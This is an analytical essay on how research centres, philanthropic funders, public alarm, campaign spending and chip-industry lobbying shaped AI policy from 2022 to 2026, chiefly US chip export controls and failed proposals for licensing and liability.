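The 2022 chip controls are the strongest evidence that experts influenced policy. Researchers at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) had worked out where the chip supply chain was vulnerable and argued for export limits. One of them, Saif Khan, made the case to the Senate in March 2021 and joined the National Security Council the next month. CSET's founding director, Jason Matheny, also went to the White House, where he oversaw policy on technology and national security.

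CSET wrote in its review of 2022 that it had contributed to the export control discussions throughout the year, including by warning about the harm done by earlier satellite controls. ChinaTalk's *CSET* credits the centre's research with transforming the debate. The first account is the centre's own and the second is an admirer's, so neither shows that the chip controls depended on CSET. The government had already used the same legal tools against Huawei. The experts probably influenced the design of the controls more than the decision to impose them.

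Matheny later ran RAND, a large policy research organisation. In October 2023 he told staff that its analyses had "informed new export controls" and a coming White House action, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*. The revised chip rule and Biden's order both came out that month, which makes his claim plausible, although the head of a think tank has reason to exaggerate its influence.

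The same people failed when they asked for a policy that needed a new law. In April 2023 Jeff Alstott, a RAND scientist, circulated a plan for licensing advanced AI that he said he had shared with about 40 congressional staff from both parties. Matheny recommended licensing to a House committee. Their listeners were worried, but Congress did not act. BIS could restrict chips by publishing a rule, whereas licensing needed a majority in both chambers and probably a new agency.

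### Who paid for the experts

Much of the money for this work came from Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), whose main funders are Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Politico's 2023 investigation, *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, lists $97 million for CSET in two grants and more than $15 million for RAND that spring. Open Philanthropy also put nearly $3 million into starting the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which pays the salaries of technology fellows in government offices.

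The Washington Examiner counted nine Horizon fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones. Another fellow studied export controls at BIS. Funding could also be specific. Good Ventures' *Institute for Security and Technology* (2025) records a smaller grant of $240,597 for research and workshops on enforcing the chip controls.

Critics objected to the funders' financial ties. Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic, and Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, told Politico that fellows should not work on subjects in which their funders have an interest. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, argued that licensing would entrench the few companies able to comply with it. Suresh Venkatasubramanian of Brown University, who had helped write the Biden White House's Blueprint for an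 AI Bill of Rights, said that Congress might give technology only "one shot" and waste it on speculative dangers.

Horizon replied that it does not screen fellows for their views or direct them to particular offices. Open Philanthropy's spokesman, Mike Levine, said that rules for frontier models would burden OpenAI and Anthropic most and not affect smaller developers. Moskovitz promised to give any profit from Anthropic to philanthropy. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark had also opposed licensing because it looked like "picking winners".

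Given the replies, the funders are unlikely to be motivated by private profit. The complaint about disclosure is stronger, because the public cannot easily tell who pays an aide working on a bill. Banks had a Horizon fellow in his office before he introduced a chip bill in 2025, and his staff did not answer when the Examiner asked whether the fellow had worked on it.

In 2026 the Bull Moose Project, an advocacy group, claimed that a network around Coefficient Giving had spent $5.9 billion. Pixel Envy's *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing* calls the New York Post's report on the claim deceptive. Coefficient Giving also funds global health and animal welfare, so its total spending is a poor measure of its influence on AI policy.

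### The alarm of 2023

ChatGPT's release led to two well-known open letters. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute asked developers to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. In May the Center for AI Safety, which had received $5.2 million from Open Philanthropy, published a one-sentence statement comparing the risk of extinction from AI to the risks of pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it.

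That month, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Senate hearing that the United States should create an agency to license the most capable models. In September, senators questioned technology executives and researchers at a closed forum. After another hearing that month, at which Alstott testified, the Republican senator Mitt Romney said the testimony had "underscored the fright that exists in my soul". Congress held more forums and hearings but did not legislate.

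Leaders who could act alone did more. *Generative AI, generating crisis* (Cheung, 2025) finds that a sense of threat to humanity changed how Britain approached AI. Sunak could set up a testing institute without a new law. In Sweden, by contrast, politicians were relatively quiet. *Setting the AI Agenda* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2024) studied newspaper opinion pieces from before and after ChatGPT and found preliminary evidence that academics were leading the debate.

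The focus on extinction had critics outside industry too. The AI Now Institute's *Recasting regulation as a barrier to innovation* argues that this focus drew attention away from enforcing existing laws against companies. Tech Policy Press' *The end of the beginning for AI policy* warns that campaigners who ask for restrictive rules early have to rely on speculation to describe the dangers vividly, and risk losing credibility if those dangers are slow to appear.

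### The break-ins of July 2026

The July break-ins gave campaigners incidents to point to. Within five months, Trump had his accord, California had sued OpenAI, and the European Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic. House members from both parties formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which had more than two dozen members by late November. Lau and colleagues report that the caucus plans to help write bills and to use its members' contacts to find the cause when an AI system malfunctions.

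None of this is federal law, but five months is a short time for Congress. The EU was already discussing a bill when ChatGPT was released, and its duties still took almost three years to come into force.

### Fit with what governments already wanted

Schiff's 2023 study examined 63 federal AI documents from 2016 to 2020. Many mentioned ethics, but the events, statistics and solutions they presented were mostly about economic growth and foreign competition. Schiff suggests that broad social aims lost out because officials could not easily turn them into workable proposals, or because they conflicted with encouraging innovation. Agencies also interpreted general statements about ethics through their usual habits and tools.

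Schiff's later study, *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers* (2024), compared about 4.9 million public tweets about AI with 1,477 from members of Congress between 2017 and 2019. He tested whether a rise in one group's attention predicted a later rise in the other's. Public attention predicted later attention in Congress only when people discussed AI in general or its economic side, not when they discussed its ethics.

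His counts also show how little talk reveals about action:

- Ethics appeared in 413 of the congressional tweets, or 28 per cent.
- International competition appeared in 187, or 13 per cent.

Yet competition led to the first major controls. Twitter users are not typical voters, and the study ends before ChatGPT's release, so it cannot explain measures from 2023 or later. It does suggest that officials who care about a subject can adopt strong measures without much public discussion.

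Existing goals also help explain which measures survived a change of president. Trump repealed Biden's reporting duties but kept the American testing institute, which now also assesses Chinese models. But rivalry with China can be used to justify opposite policies, since the Biden administration cited it as a reason for blocking sales of advanced chips to China and the Trump administration as a reason for allowing their sale.

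### Voters and campaign money

Polls found support for AI safety rules well before the 2026 elections, though people can support a policy without basing their vote on it. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* cites a Gallup survey from October 2025 in which 80 per cent of Americans wanted rules on AI safety and data security even if that meant developing AI more slowly.

In NBC's exit poll in November 2026, two-thirds of voters thought AI would do society more harm than good, and 56 per cent called AI and data centres crucial or a major factor in their vote, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’* and NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. Because the second question combined AI with data centres, the 56 per cent may include people who were angry about a data centre's effect on electricity bills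 but had no view on loss of control of AI.

Two networks of political groups spent heavily on either side of the regulation debate:

| | Public First | Leading the Future |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | stricter regulation | light federal rules |
| Backers | Anthropic, its chief executive and others | the investor Marc Andreessen, OpenAI's president and others |
| Spending | more than $63 million | at least $54 million |
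| Candidates elected | 10 of 17 | 41 of 48, two races undecided |

Leading the Future's better record means little, because it backed many candidates in safe seats. In *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, White (2026) found that the side with cryptocurrency and AI money had lost nine of the twelve competitive races called by the next morning. Her count does not separate the two industries, and Democrats were winning across the country for other reasons as well.

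The most important contest for safety laws was in June, when Alex Bores, who helped write New York's frontier AI law, lost a Democratic primary for Congress. Leading the Future had spent $8 million against him, and Public First had spent $15 million supporting him. The attack led OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, to drop a planned $25 million donation after his employees objected. In November, Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, won a seat in Congress with Public First's help.

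Anthropic's money makes the charge of self-interest harder to dismiss than it was in 2023, since the company would be subject to the rules its allies propose. But its opponents are also paying to influence rules for their own businesses, and they have the easier task. A federal bill has to get through both chambers and past the president, so a lobby can win by stopping it at any of these points.

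*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) argues that making AI a more pressing public issue could change policy, as campaigns on civil rights, climate and guns did. Politicians do respond to concrete complaints. On 3 December 2026 Trump signed a law to speed up permits for energy and infrastructure projects. It also requires new data centres to plan how they will pay for the extra electricity they need or to build their own supply. Neenan (2026), in *Trump Signs Bill to Speed Up Permitting for Energy and Broadband Projects*, describes the electricity provision as a way to address public concerns. That provision does nothing about dangerous models, and the law as a whole should help companies build data centres faster.

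### Nvidia's victory in 2025

The Republican senator Jim Banks proposed the GAIN AI Act in 2025, after Trump let Nvidia resume selling the H20 to China. The act would have required chipmakers to offer advanced chips to American customers before selling them to China and other countries of concern. The Senate included it in its version of the annual defence bill.

The bill drew an unusual mix of supporters, including the Center for AI Safety's political arm as well as Microsoft and Amazon, which wanted the chips for themselves. Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies argued that TSMC could not make enough chips for everyone, so each one Nvidia sold to China would leave one fewer for other customers (Transformer's *What the GAIN AI Act could mean for chip exports*).

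Nvidia said that it was not depriving American customers and that the bill would "solve a problem that does not exist". Reason's *The GAIN AI Act Looks More Like Protectionism Than National Security* (2025) makes a broader case against the bill, citing a Federal Reserve Bank of New York study which found that export controls had cut the market value of affected American suppliers by $130 billion within 20 days. Reason is right that the bill mixed two aims, because a rule that lets China buy whatever Americans don't want is poorly suited to protecting national security.

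The White House also lobbied against the GAIN AI Act. Jensen Huang met Trump and leading members of Congress on 3 December 2025, and congressional leaders left the Act out of the final defence bill, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia scores lobbying win as US Congress rejects chip export bill*. Five days later, Trump approved H200 sales to China. Although Senator Banks's bill failed, the January licensing rule adopted a version of its main idea by barring exports that would delay American orders.

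### What changed by December 2026

The next attempt followed the same course for most of 2026. In July senators put a version of the AI OVERWATCH Act, also sponsored by Banks, into their defence bill. Nvidia and AMD asked the administration to help remove the chip provisions, according to Asianet Newsable's *NVDA, AMD Reportedly Push Trump To Ease China Restrictions In Defense Bill*. On 23 November the House-passed version still contained nothing comparable (Kasanmascheff, in *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*). By 3 December congressional leaders had agreed to include all three chip bills.

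Several possible explanations fail because they also applied in 2025. The defence bill was just as important then, Banks was also a sponsor, AI safety groups already supported chip limits, and both parties worried about China. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution argues in Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) that Trump will have to sign because he wants money for defence and the war with Iran. That may explain why he would accept the bills, but not why Congress included them this time.

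Nvidia's position in Washington changed the most. On 29 October the New York Times reported on Huang's relationship with the former Megaspeed executive. Huang resigned on 12 November and returned 11 days later, after Trump pressed the board to reinstate him. Talking Points Memo's *Why Republicans Joining Dems in Pledges to Go After Chip Export Controls* reported the next day that support for chip limits might be large enough to override a veto. At his Senate hearing on 3 December, a year to the day after his successful visit, Huang said that American companies should get the most advanced chips first. Banks then reminded him that Nvidia had spent $5 million fighting the earlier bill.

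The new restrictions also cost Nvidia less. The GAIN AI Act would have covered the H20, which the company still hoped to sell in China. According to Eastland, the main target of the AI OVERWATCH Act is now Blackwell-class chips, which Trump has repeatedly said China should not have. Nvidia had also told investors to expect no revenue from China. The White House would therefore give up much less than in 2025, at least if H200 sales remain legal.

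The election probably helped, since Democratic leaders wanted the provisions and were about to control both chambers. But Republicans still ran Congress and had to agree. The House Foreign Affairs Committee had backed an earlier version almost unanimously in January, so the scandal mostly weakened opposition to a policy that already had wide support. The scandal led to quicker progress on chips than the July break-ins did on model safety, although it didn't involve an AI system malfunctioning or causing harm. The chip bills were already written and served a goal that most of Congress shared.

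The bills could still fail. Brendan Steinhauser, head of the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, told Marketplace that the chance of at least a couple of them passing was as high as 65 per cent.

### Proposals that produced no measure

**A licensing agency.** In 2023 Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, proposed requiring companies to get a licence from a new agency to develop advanced AI. Altman had endorsed the idea, but Congress never created the agency. Lori Trahan's latest outline of the FRONTIER Act borrows part of the approach. Developers that had spent at least $5 billion on AI in the previous three years would have independent assessors on site, whom the Commerce Department would eventually choose. If a company failed to fix a serious problem, the department could hold a hearing and then order it to act, Kasanmascheff reports. These rules would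 be much stronger than the White House accord, but companies would not need permission before releasing a model.

No government adopted the pause that the Future of Life Institute asked for in 2023. A pause would have conflicted with the goal of staying ahead of China, which has produced the strongest American measures. Governments would also have needed a way to check that every large developer had stopped, and none existed.

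Hawley and the Democratic senator Dick Durbin introduced a bill in September 2025 to let people sue AI developers under federal product liability law, but it has not passed. Developers object to paying for harm that other people do with their models, a concern that also helped defeat California's SB 1047. But Lau and colleagues report that a group of business leaders has asked the new Congress for liability rules. Without a federal law, injured people have to rely on state law, most of which judges and legislators developed for other products.

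In July 2024 Britain's new Labour government repeated, in vaguer terms, its manifesto promise of binding AI rules. It has not introduced a bill, although 89 per cent of British voters want an independent AI regulator with real enforcement powers, according to a poll cited in *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*. The Guardian reported in February 2025 that ministers had delayed the bill to stay in line with the Trump administration. A British law would apply mainly to American companies, several of which already cooperate with the testing institute, so ministers may see little reason to risk a quarrel with Washington.
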